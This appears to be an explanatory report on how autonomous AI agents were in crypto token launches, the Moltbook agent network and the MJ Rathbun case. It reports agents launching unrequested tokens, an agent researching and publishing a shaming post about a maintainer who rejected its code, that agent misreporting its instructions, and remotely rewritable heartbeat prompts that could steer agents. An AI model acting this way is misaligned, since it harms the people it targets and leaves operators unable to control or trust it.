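| Who approved the launch? | Clanker's model read the post as a request and code deployed the token; no person appears to have checked it | Model's choice and code |
| Who could have stopped it? | Aether by declining, or the developers by switching off either bot | Model's choice and human |

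The decision to launch was naaate's. Aether's model could have declined, so it had some part in the launch. But developers train such models to be helpful, the request looked harmless, and the steps were already laid out, so the model's agreement is weak evidence of what Aether would have done without being asked.

The name, however, came from Aether. naaate attributes its theme to the Higher ethos in the bot's programming, which is plausible. The request may also have suggested the theme, since a human was asking an AI to work with another bot, and the description is about humans working with AI. Running the request again without the text about Higher would help separate these influences. Even if Higher's values made an uplifting name very likely, there is no record of Martin writing "Luminous" beforehand.

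### How the story changed as the price rose

CoinMarketCap's *Luminous price* lists a peak of $81.51 per token on 15 November 2024, a week after the launch. There were a million tokens, so the market capitalisation was about $81.5 million. By late November 2026 it had fallen 99.8%, to about $163,000.

On 19 November, four days after the peak, Chase B (2024) wrote in *How did two unmonitored AI agents create the LUM token* that the bots had made the token "with no human involvement at any stage", but the same article quotes naaate's request in full. It also contrasts Luminous with GOAT, which Truth Terminal only promoted. The two bots did more of the work on Luminous than Truth Terminal did on GOAT, but Chase B writes as if they had decided on the launch as well as carried it out.

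Penn 風と (2024), in *Behind LUM, it may be an experiment by the Coinbase team itself*, similarly calls the token's creation entirely autonomous after describing how naaate tagged Aether. The article adds that Aether mistook Clanker for a project's account, not realizing it was another AI. If so, Aether's model was following an instruction to tag an account, not trying to found an economy with another AI. The evidence for the Coinbase theory is thin, consisting of the company's interest in AI and some friendly posts by people in its circle.

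At the time, Bankless' *5 Base Tokens Blending AI and Memecoin Magic* explained more accurately that someone had prompted Aether to prompt Clanker. Traders had a reason to prefer the grander version, because a memecoin's price depends on its story. naaate, who became the token's unofficial organiser, listed "the first AI-to-AI token" among ideas traders could rally around, but considered one bot tagging another "technically not a very remarkable feat".

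### Thirteen tokens that nobody requested

Three hours after Luminous, the same bots began a series of launches that could much more plausibly be called independent. After a prompt from another user, Aether recognised in its posts that Clanker was an AI, and the two disagreed about collaboration. ting found this funny and shared it in another channel. The bots began replying to each other there, and more than 100 replies followed.

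About 71 posts into the exchange, Aether wrote that Clanker was a living paradox, and at 01:10:17 on 9 November Clanker issued a token called PARADOX. By 01:38:25 it had issued twelve more, with names such as WISDOM, KOANS and ESSENCE. Aether tried to launch another three, but Clanker did not issue them. People had to shut Clanker down to end the loop. Martin had not known what his bot was doing.

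Nobody had asked for any of these tokens, but Clanker kept posting that its sole purpose was to deploy tokens, and ting credits it with convincing Aether to launch some. That claim presumably reflects instructions from Clanker's developers. If so, their prompt reached Aether through Clanker's posts, as an outsider's suggestion.

The bots' code also kept the exchange going. Aether tried several times to end the conversation, but each reply apparently triggered another run of the other bot. The models could only produce another post unless their frameworks gave them a way to stay silent.

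The thirteen launches show plenty of operational autonomy, but they aren't a clear case of goal autonomy. The bots went from an argument to a series of financial transactions that nobody chose or approved. The episode is unusually well documented because anyone can check the tokens and their launch times on the blockchain. The link to Clanker's instructions is less certain because the evidence comes from the posts, not the prompts. The exchange was set off by a post from ting, who disclosed holding small amounts of CLANKER and LUM.

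### Character files, permitted actions and wallets

Martin built Aether for one community, but most people who want a token-trading bot start from a general framework. Two popular ones are ElizaOS, which is open source, and GAME. GAME comes from the company behind Virtuals Protocol, a platform for creating agents and selling tokens attached to them.

*Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of an ElizaOS agent. The operator writes a character file that specifies the agent's background, traits and style, the model it uses and what it can do, including blockchain transactions. Providers are pieces of code that add current information to the prompt, such as the time or the wallet's balance. One provider uses recent messages to calculate how bored the agent should be. Actions are the framework's tools, and evaluators are programs that extract facts from conversations and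 store them as memories.

The plug-in for the Solana blockchain includes actions for swapping tokens, transferring them and using Pump.fun, the website where someone issued GOAT. Its code limits how the model can use these actions. In the published example of a swap, a program calculates a trust score and blocks the trade if the score is below a minimum. Another program converts a level of conviction (none, low, medium or high) into an amount to buy.

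Gao and colleagues call Eliza agents autonomous, but emphasise that every part of the framework is "a regular Typescript program under the full control of its user". These descriptions are compatible if "control" means control over the program. The operator decides which model to call, which actions to offer and which checks to apply, but can't fix the model's answer in advance without turning the agent into a workflow.

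In GAME, a model called the high-level planner sets tasks and passes them to workers, which are lower-level planners that choose from functions the developer has supplied. The developer also writes a description of each worker and function, and according to Virtuals' documentation, these descriptions control which ones the agent calls. An early demonstration, Virtuals' *GAME*, put ten agents in a Wild West town in the online game platform Roblox. One was a raider named Ignacio Morales, whose character card gave him a past betrayal and the goal of causing maximum chaos and robbing the rich. The planner turned this card, the state of the game and his memories into tasks.

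*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) explains that Virtuals gives each agent a unique token that serves as its identity and wallet address. Separate tokens linked to the agent go on sale to the public, and a formula raises their price as people buy. Tokens are part of the platform's standard launch process, so their existence doesn't imply that the agent decided to issue them.

Yu and colleagues also examined ten AI investment projects and found that only three actively traded with pooled funds. Four projects had public wallet addresses, but even for those the researchers couldn't tell whether software or a person had initiated a given transaction, because the ledger records the same signature either way. In interviews, the teams behind both frameworks said that genuinely autonomous trading was rare, and the ElizaOS team added that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.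 Their account is more convincing than the promotional claims because they had no obvious reason to play down their own products.

### CLAWD, CLAWNCH and OpenClaw agents

Token launches surged again in early 2026, when OpenClaw made it easy to run an agent at home. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* reported that Clanker created 21,870 tokens on 2 February 2026, about one every four seconds.

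One of the most heavily traded was CLAWD. Austin Griffith, a member of the Ethereum Foundation, had set up an agent with a crypto wallet, and the token appeared a day later, on 26 January. Griffith clarified that neither he nor the agent had deployed it. A third person had launched the token and directed all of its trading fees to the agent. Someone looking only at the payments could easily have concluded that the agent had started a business. (Scammers launched an unrelated coin under the same name while OpenClaw was changing its own name from Clawd, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre.)

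CLAWNCH is the token of Clawnch, a launchpad that lets bots issue tokens and collect the fees. The Defiant counted over 8,600 launches by 3 February and more than $1.3 million in fees for the agents, an average of about $150 per token. By late May, Clawnch's index of launches on its own and related services had passed 140,000. People using developer tools made some of these launches, so the total isn't a count of decisions by agents.

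Base's *Clawnch Plugin*, a guide from the blockchain that hosts these tokens, describes one way to launch a token through Clawnch. The agent submits a wallet address, a name of up to 64 characters and a symbol of up to 16, and Clawnch returns a transaction for the user to approve. The submitted wallet receives 80% of the creator's fees and Clawnch receives 20%. The guide tells agents to "never initiate a burn or deploy the user didn't ask for" (a burn permanently destroys tokens). Agent Skills' *Clanker SDK* reproduces similar advice from an OpenClaw skill file, which adds instructions for a particular job to an agent's prompt. The file says to use the skill "when the user wants to deploy a new token". An agent with these instructions would be going against its prompt if it launched a token unasked, unless its operator had added other instructions.

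### Later launches without a clear request

The best-known successor to Luminous also began with a request. On 7 March 2025, an X user called domin asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, for the name and symbol of a token to launch through Bankr, a bot that uses Clanker's system. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot and DRB. Bankless' *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (2025) says the user then deployed it. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that Bankr's developers stopped their bot from responding to Grok after 17 tokens had appeared, which suggests Grok's own posts could trigger launches. Grok may have produced some of the other tokens without a specific request, but we would need to see the posts that preceded each one to confirm this.

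Spore.fun, an experiment built on the Eliza framework, creates new agents under a standing rule rather than in response to individual requests. Each agent has a token, and *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that an agent can "give birth" to two new agents once its token's total value reaches a threshold ($500,000 at the time). The parent's token holders vote on what the new agents will be like. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) stresses that markets and online attention, rather than a fixed benchmark, determine which agents succeed. People still wrote the rule for reproduction, and people's purchases and votes influence when agents reproduce and what the new agents are like.

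Many more candidates come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) interpreted the token activity there as agents driving "an autonomous economy". In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) found that most posts were short standardised commands. These were largely for claiming units of existing tokens, though some launched new tokens through services such as Clawnch. Ayan attributes the rapid spread of the claiming scheme to operators who configured their agents to take part, and cautions that outsiders can't tell an autonomous agent from one that a person is directing.

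Clawnch's records have the same limitation. They list an agent name and the service each launch came through, and registered agents must sign a cryptographic challenge before deploying. Some entries are anonymous posts. The signature proves that a program or person with the agent's key made the launch, but not whether an operator told the agent to launch a token. The PARADOX series is better evidence of launches without a request than any of these later cases, because the conversation that led to it was public.

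## Moltbook: a social network said to run without humans

Moltbook is a discussion site that looks much like Reddit, but its rules let only AI agents post. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it in late January 2026. Within a week, people were quoting its posts as evidence that AI agents had founded religions, become conscious and turned against humanity. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw. Each post carried an agent's name, but the name didn't show whether a person had told the agent what to write.

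According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Schlicht installed OpenClaw on a new Mac mini, named his agent Clawd Clawderberg and told it what site he wanted. He later said that AI had written all the code. Willison recorded 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts on 30 January in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). A few days later, the site claimed 1.5 million agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) includes a later copy of the homepage that shows over 2.8 million agents and about 1.5 million posts, so more than a million agents had never posted.

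### Religions, manifestos and fake screenshots

The best-known religion was Crustafarianism, which an agent founded on 29 January around jokes about lobsters and moulting. The founding post said 63 "Prophet seats" remained. Other agents wrote about consciousness, and most of all about losing their memories between sessions. Some declared humanity obsolete or proposed a private language, and three planned a strike for 1 March.

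*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) records that Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was also impressed, but Platformer found that the screenshots he quoted were fake. A popular post in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details was also fake. Several posts about private communication between agents seem to have been advertisements. The blogger Scott Alexander looked into eudaemon_0, an agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging, and found that its human user had made the messaging app it preferred (*Moltbook*, Astral Codex Ten).

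Agents can write posts on these subjects without a human author, though. In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Best Of Moltbook*, Alexander reported that he sent his own agent to the site and its comments closely resembled the others. Reddit is also a major source of training data, so language models imitate its users well. Anthropic, whose Claude models powered many of the agents, had already found two Claude-based agents chatting all night about "eternal transcendence" instead of running a vending machine. The Infinite Backrooms conversations had drifted to similar topics. Training is therefore a plausible source of the talk of consciousness, whether a human or an agent started the thread.

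### How an OpenClaw agent joins and posts

Willison's description of the sign-up process shows how much of an agent's activity on Moltbook starts with a person.

1. The operator sends the agent a link to Moltbook's skill file, with a request to follow the instructions in it.
2. The agent downloads the files, registers an account and sends the operator a link for claiming it.
3. The operator posts on X to verify ownership.
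4. The agent adds a few lines to HEARTBEAT.md, the file it reads whenever OpenClaw's timer wakes it. If at least four hours have passed since its last visit, the agent should fetch Moltbook's current heartbeat instructions from the web, follow them and note the time.

The timer runs in code, but the four-hour rule is only an instruction in a prompt. At OpenClaw's usual half-hour interval, the timer calls the model eight times in four hours, and the model can misjudge the time on any of those calls. OpenClaw's current documentation describes a stricter option, in which code tracks each task's interval and skips the model call if nothing is due.

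The fourth step also lets Moltbook's owners influence what the agents do. They can rewrite the heartbeat instructions at any time, and every agent that follows the rule will fetch the new version. Willison warned that anyone who hacked the site could do the same. Moltbook's skill file also suggested topics for posts, including advice on a tricky problem, something the agent had "helped your human with today", and AI or agent life. An agent that posted about life as an agent may just have been following that suggestion.

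The personality file, SOUL.md, has a similar effect. OpenClaw's current default opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." According to the file, the agent wakes up fresh each session and its files are its memory. If the agents had similar text in their prompts in January, it isn't surprising that so many wrote about identity and forgetting. The default also instructs the agent to check before taking public actions "nobody asked for", while another version, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md*, instructs it to be careful with "anything public". Under the first wording, an agent whose operator had asked it to join Moltbook could reasonably post there without checking.

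Operators could add whatever they liked to these defaults. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an experiment with agents on Moltbook, used a rule file called Maverick that gave the agent "FULL autonomy" on the site. The file told the agent not to wait for human input and that it was "better to engage than stay silent". This gives the agent a lot of operational autonomy, but its tendency to post often comes from the prompt. Alexander searched X for ordinary operators' prompts and found four descriptions, most of them variations on "be crazy" or "go viral". People who had written the posts themselves had little reason to report it, so the sample probably makes the agents look more autonomous than they were.

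A post could reach the site in at least three ways.

| Question | Heartbeat | Operator's request | Direct submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what started it? | Timer in the code | Human at the time | Human, or a script a human wrote |
| Who chose the topic? | Model's choice, training and prompt | Human, sometimes leaving it to the model | Human |
| Who wrote the text? | Model | Model, or human word for word | Human, or any program |
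| What did readers see? | An agent's post | An agent's post | An agent's post |

### The 17,000 owners and the open database

Submitting posts directly required very little skill. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how its researchers examined the site on 31 January and found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Because Moltbook hadn't set any access rules, this key let anyone read and change the whole database, which held API keys for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and over 4,000 private conversations. An API key works like a password for software, so a stranger could use one to post as the agent it belonged to. 404 Media also reported that anyone could take over the site's agents. Wiz demonstrated the problem by editing a live post, and Moltbook had closed the holes by 01:00 UTC on 1 February.

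Closing them didn't stop people from posting as their own agents. Anyone who had registered an agent had its key and could use that key to submit text they had written. Moltbook had no way to check whether a model had produced the text.

The database listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". That fairly describes the registrations, but the average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* reports a claim by Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, that his own agent had registered hundreds of thousands of accounts, which Moltbook did nothing to limit. Among agents that posted or commented, Li's data suggest about three per owner (55,932 agents and 18,651 owners).

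Owning an agent doesn't mean writing its posts. Alexander pointed out that comments were appearing too fast for people to have written them all, but that any particularly interesting post might still have started with a human. Learning more required a way to tell from the outside which posts had.

### Li's timing test

Li, of Tsinghua University, proposed judging whether an agent is autonomous by when it posts. An agent that runs on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent at irregular times. The test uses the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Perfectly even gaps give a CoV of 0. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed.

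The first version of the study is dated 7 February 2026. A revised version extended the data to 10 February and raised the number of posts an agent needed to receive a score.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Agents | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts needed for a score | 3 | 5 |
| Agents with a score | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Regular (CoV below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
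| Mixed (0.5 to 1) | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Irregular (above 1) | 36.8% | 54.8% |

With a few more days of data and a stricter minimum, the split between regular and irregular agents went from roughly even to mostly irregular. These shares cover only agents with a score, which were 18% of the total in the revised version. The 1,510 regular agents were under 3% of all agents that posted or commented.

Li then searched for the first appearance of six viral subjects and compared how common each was before and after a Moltbook outage.

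| Subject | Timing of the first author | Fall after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Promotion of cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | No score | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | No score | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

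None of the six started with a clearly regular agent. Li concluded that the famous posts were mostly human performances and that a person had prompted an agent to post about consciousness.

The verdicts depend on a loose rule. A subject counted as human-seeded if its first author was irregular or if it became less than half as common after the outage. But a subject can become much less common without people having seeded it. The phrase "my human" became almost four times rarer, and Li traces it to Moltbook's skill file. The search for each subject's origin was also crude, since any post containing "existence" or "awareness" counted as being about consciousness. The earliest match discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered this too sophisticated for an untrained system, but a language model can easily write such a post.

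The study's best evidence of manipulation comes from four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of those collected up to 5 February. They posted nearly all of them on 5 February itself. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Someone was almost certainly running the accounts together with a script. Their comments were more varied than usual, so a model may well have written the text.

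### Agents that fail the test with no human involved

A simple model shows what the CoV can detect. Suppose an agent wakes every $T$ hours and writes one post with probability $p$ each time, and no person intervenes. The number of wakings from one post to the next averages $1/p$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-p}/p$. Multiplying both by $T$ converts them to hours, and $T$ then cancels:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{T\sqrt{1-p}\,/\,p}{T/p} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

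The result is below 0.5 only when $p$ is above 0.75, so an agent has to post at more than three out of four wakings to count as autonomous. An agent that usually finds nothing worth adding and posts at one waking in ten scores 0.95. Whether to post is one of the main decisions the heartbeat leaves to the model, yet the test penalises agents for choosing not to. The first author to express hostility to humans scored 0.88, the same as an undisturbed agent that posts at 22% of its wakings.

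With one post at a time, the score in this model can't exceed 1. It can if the agent writes several. For $k$ posts in quick succession at each waking when it posts at all, the formula becomes

$$\text{CoV} = \sqrt{k(2-p)-1}$$

because most of the gaps are now close to zero and a few are long. Two posts at every waking give a CoV of about 1, and three give 1.41.

OpenClaw's settings add more irregularity, because operators can restrict heartbeats to certain hours and the framework postpones a heartbeat if the agent is busy. The table gives scores for some invented agents.

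| Behaviour | CoV | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| A script posts the same human-written advert every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| Agent posts at 8:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 20:00, with heartbeats off overnight | 0.58 | Mixed |
| Agent posts at one waking in ten | 0.95 | Mixed |
| Agent writes three posts at every waking | 1.41 | Human-influenced |
| Agent posts every four hours from 30 January to 10 February, except during a 44-hour outage | 1.13 | Human-influenced |

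The last row could affect the whole study. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the outage. If the outage stayed in, it added one long gap to the record of every agent that posted both before and after it. That could explain part of the jump in irregular agents between the two versions. In the two periods after the restart that Li scored separately, 47.9% and then 39.3% of agents were regular, compared with 15.3% overall. The outage can't be the full explanation, because only 9.2% were regular around the peak before the shutdown.

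The same problem weakens the test's main validation. Li found that 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and took this as proof that agents under human control had returned first. But agents that came back early were especially likely to have the outage in their record. The revised version also raises the overall share to 54.8% but still compares the 87.7% with the old figure. And because the restart cancelled every agent's key, a person had to reconnect each one. An owner who did so quickly was paying attention but did not necessarily write the agent's posts. Elsewhere, the revised version explains the 47.9% by saying that heartbeat agents resumed first because they needed no manual reconfiguration. This contradicts both the claim that human-controlled agents returned first and the report that every key was cancelled.

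The dates of the shutdown are also uncertain. The study's revised version dates it from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is nearly 68 hours, not 44. Wiz was still editing a live post early on 1 February, so the shutdown probably began a day later than the study states. If so, the before-and-after comparison leaves out about a day of posts.

In the first version, other signs of human involvement were consistent with the timing. For example, irregular agents more often belonged to X accounts with no followers, and their posts were more promotional. These relationships almost disappeared in the revised version, so the argument depended mostly on the shutdown.

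The regular agents don't fit the theory very well either. They posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that checks Moltbook every four hours and posts once per visit can post only six times. Many of them must have been running on some other schedule, possibly as plain scripts. Li treats machine-like timing as a sign of autonomy in posts but as a sign of a human operator for the four prolific commenters.

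Even a correct score would only show what started each run. Li treats posting on a regular schedule as a sign of autonomy, but people set that schedule. Suppose one operator writes "found a religion about lobsters" in SOUL.md and then leaves the agent alone. The agent posts on schedule, so it counts as autonomous. Another operator types "post whatever you like" at irregular times, and her agent counts as human-influenced, although the model chooses every subject.

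The study's other well-known result is that human influence fades as agents reply to each other. The first version put its half-life at 0.65 levels of reply. The revised version gives 0.58 for threads started by irregular agents and 0.72 for those started by regular agents, using the curve $y(d) = ae^{-\lambda d} + c$, where $d$ is the depth of the reply and the half-life is $\ln 2/\lambda$. This decay is largely a fall in word count. In threads from irregular agents, the opening posts averaged 119 words, first-level replies 65 and second-level replies 16. For regular agents the averages were 67, 68 and 38, which does not look much like exponential decay. Only 267 threads went two levels deep, and replies are often shorter than the posts they answer. A one-line reply can also follow a human's idea closely, so word counts are weak evidence of influence.

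### Other studies of the site

Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* used writing style instead of timing to judge whether humans or AI wrote the 1,000 most popular posts. A language model's judgment counted for 70% of the result, and statistics such as sentence length counted for the rest. About two thirds of the posts seemed to be written by humans, as did 54 of the 93 posts flagged for power-seeking, though posts that seemed AI-written were 1.43 times as likely to be flagged. The researchers acknowledged that people could have had an AI write their posts or told their agents to seek power, neither of which can be detected from writing style.

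This result is compatible with Alexander's view that models wrote most of the site, because people had the most reason to write or promote the popular posts. For instance, an agent named Shellraiser declared itself king and collected 316,416 upvotes, which Alexander attributed to a hack. A memecoin in its name soon had a nominal market value of $4.35 million. Commercial projects were also prominent among the accounts that *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* found to best connect separate parts of the network. They included a culture magazine, eudaemon_0 with its messaging app, and an agent that helped others launch tokens.

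Some researchers took the site's description of itself at face value. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are "no human users in the interaction loop", which Wiz's findings contradict. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* calls the agents' posting "discretionary social activity", although the standard set-up included an instruction to visit every four hours. Both papers' measurements of the text may still be sound, but the text reflects a mixture of human and model decisions.

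*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the agents either gave an "as-if performance", a thin imitation of human conversation, or had a social life very unlike ours. Li's network data point to a more mundane cause. Only about 1% of the links between agents went both ways, compared with 20–30% in human networks, and 86% of first contacts were replies to new posts with few upvotes. An agent that runs every four hours, reads the latest posts and replies to one would produce much the same pattern, since the framework gives it little opportunity to keep up a relationship with another agent.

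### What was new about Moltbook

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered Moltbook the first group of agents to combine large scale with "the messiness of the real world", according to Platformer. Earlier experiments were much smaller, such as one in 2023 in which researchers at Stanford and Google put 25 agents in a simulated town. On Moltbook, thousands of agents with different owners, tasks and files read each other's posts, and no single person wrote the prompts for all of them.

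Alexander set aside whether the agents meant what they wrote and asked whether their posts had real causes and effects. Some had real causes. His own agent commented on what happens to an agent between sessions, then connected the subject to the files it was debugging for him at the time. He had sent the agent to the site but hadn't supplied that connection.

The clearest effect of one agent on another involved AI-Noon, whose owner used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times. AI-Noon began commenting on posts like a Muslim jurist. eudaemon_0 then brought up AI-Noon's distinction between *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (showing off) so often that Alexander called it monomania. He guessed that the messaging app was keeping AI-Noon's words in eudaemon_0's prompt. A human choice started this chain, but nobody appears to have decided that an agent promoting a messaging app should lecture others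 on sincerity. Like the PARADOX tokens, the habit came from agents feeding text to each other.

Other effects were small. At least one agent seems to have earned a dollar in cryptocurrency by reviewing a product and posting about it. Most projects ended soon after they were announced, and Alexander's verdict after the first weekend was "not too real yet". He attributed this to the limits of the models at the time. Even the best succeeded only half the time at tasks that took a person about four hours, so agents could write a manifesto but not build up a religion. He expected the limit to rise quickly.

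Crustafarianism lasted longer than most, and Alexander suspected that a person was helping it. The agent's owner, known as rk, maintained that the agent had founded the religion "while I slept". Li's timing score can't show whether a person helped, since an agent could post irregularly all night on its own. rk could settle the question by publishing the prompt, the personality file and a log of the run.

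### The sale to Meta

Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) reported the sale on 10 March, about six weeks after the launch. Meta didn't disclose the price. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were due to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit, on 16 March, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. In its statement, Meta praised Moltbook's "always-on directory" for connecting agents and didn't mention religions or consciousness. Particle.news' *Meta Acquires Moltbook, the AI‑Agent Social Network, Bringing Founders to Superintelligence Labs* cites an internal Meta post saying that existing users could stay on the site, with hints that this might be temporary.

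## MJ Rathbun: an agent's attack on a programmer and the file that shaped it

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's code. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, denied ordering the attack and published the agent's personality file. As a result, there is more evidence about this post than about almost any on Moltbook, though much of it comes from the agent and its operator.

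### The rejected code and the attack

The dispute began on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, which the project's maintainers then accept or close. On 10 February an account named crabby-rathbun opened one for matplotlib. (Mary Jane Rathbun was an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans, a favourite theme among OpenClaw users.) The agent wanted to replace one function with a faster equivalent wherever this was safe, according to the copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*.

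The task was labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). In his second blog post about the affair, Shambaugh explained that he had found the improvement himself and left it for a beginner to learn from, though writing it up took longer than making the change would have (reproduced in AI Incident Database, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, 2026). Matplotlib also requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. Shambaugh closed the request with a note that the issue was for human contributors.

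Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026) is the agent's published log of what it did next. The agent used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and past work, and found that the project had accepted at least seven of his speed improvements. One had gained 25%, so the agent accused him of hypocrisy for closing its own 36% improvement. It then wrote a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", uploaded it to its website and linked to it under the closed request. The first link was wrong, so it deleted that comment and posted another, which Willison quotes: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

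The comparison was misleading. The 36% figure that the agent used against Shambaugh came from his own benchmarks in the original issue. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, and they wouldn't have merged the code anyway.

The log ends with lessons, including "Fight back" and "Research is weaponizable". It also lists plans to appeal to other maintainers if the gatekeeping continues and to record future incidents in support of "AI contributor rights". The agent published an apology within about two days, but the attack stayed online.

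The agent was still running on 15 February and had set up a check of its pull requests every 30 minutes. In *The Complexity of Community* (Rathbun, 2026), it discussed another bot's proposal to delete three of the agent's posts, including the attack, to comply with the terms of the service that supplied its models. The agent wrote that accepting felt like surrender, then concluded that it would probably accept after archiving the posts elsewhere. It also called the site "a human's blog" in one paragraph and described itself as an AI in another. The agent's apology evidently hadn't determined what it would argue in its next post. Each new session depended on the files and comments in its context, which conflicted with each other.

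### What the operator had set up

The operator came forward with a statement six days after the attack. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the last of Shambaugh's four posts on the case, quotes the statement at length.

The operator said the agent was meant to be an "autonomous scientific coder" that found bugs in science-related open-source projects, fixed them and opened pull requests. The operator told it to create and manage its own scheduled tasks for almost everything, such as looking for projects, checking for mentions of its name and responding to issues. They also told it to build a website and blog frequently about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. A post about Shambaugh therefore fell within the agent's instructions, although nobody had told it to attack him.

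Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". This suggests that the agent sometimes checked with the operator first and that the operator told it to stop asking. If the framework had required approval for new posts, a person would have seen the attack before readers did, even if the operator had sent such messages.

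In the statement, the operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile and denied reading the post beforehand. Between those denials they wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is an admission if read literally. They probably left out a "not", since the sentence would otherwise contradict their claim to have told the agent to respond how it wanted. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports that they denied initiating the post.

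If the operator's account is true, the trace looks like this.

| Question | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what started the run? | A scheduled check probably found Shambaugh's comment | Code, set up by the model on the operator's instructions |
| Who set the goal? | The operator wanted fixes accepted; the agent turned to shaming a maintainer | Prompt and model's choice |
| Who chose the steps? | The model chose to research Shambaugh and publish a post on the blog it had been told to keep | Model's choice and prompt |
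| Who wrote the content? | The model, with the personality file in its context | Model's choice, training and prompt |
| Who approved the post? | Nobody; the operator had told the agent not to ask | Prompt |
| Who could have stopped it? | The operator, by requiring approval or switching the agent off, or the model, by not writing it | Human, code and model's choice |

The agent and its operator give slightly different accounts of the aftermath. In a comment quoted on The Shamblog, the agent wrote that it had received guidance to work out issues with maintainers and stop wasting effort on arguments, but only after the matplotlib incident. The operator maintains that their entire response was "you should act more professional". Either the agent misreported its instructions or the operator gave more instructions than they admit. The agent's account isn't reliable, since it also claimed to have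 deployed itself.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a catalogue of incidents involving AI systems, describes the attack as a manipulative attempt to get the code accepted. On that reading, shaming Shambaugh was an intermediate goal that served the operator's larger one. The plan to build a case for AI contributor rights is harder to explain this way, because it goes beyond getting code merged and the operator's statement contains no request for it. The plan is the closest this case comes to goal autonomy. But the agent doesn't seem to have done much about it except complain further on its blog, and a model could have learned this kind of protest from the many complaints by programmers in its training data.

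### The personality file

The file is short and in plain English. OpenClaw's default gives similar advice in milder terms.

| Subject | OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | Have opinions | "Have strong opinions." |
| Initiative | Be resourceful before asking | "Always figure it out first." |
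| Public actions | Take care or check first, depending on the version | No such advice |
| Editing the file | "This file is yours to evolve." | The same sentence |

Two other entries in Rathbun's file seem especially relevant. One, headed "Don't stand down", instructs the agent to push back and not to let humans or AI bully it. The other is headed "Champion Free Speech". An agent with these instructions could plausibly treat a closed pull request as bullying and respond with a blog post.

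But the attack also went against parts of the file. Its "Only Real Rule" begins "Don't be an asshole", and another entry includes the phrase "charm over cruelty". Brevity is "mandatory", but the attack was 1,100 words long. The file made some responses more likely than others, and the model had to deal with the contradictions.

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt to get around its safety training, and he found no sign of one in the file. He quotes another writer, Theahura, who called the file "a very tame configuration" and pointed out that nobody had told the agent to be malicious.

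The agent could also edit the file, so a person may not have written all of it. Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) recorded 707 edits to text files by three agents over 22 days and 335 sessions, or about two per session. Of these, 71 changed the agents' memory files. Agents evidently edit their own files routinely, but we can't tell from the total how often they rewrite their personalities.

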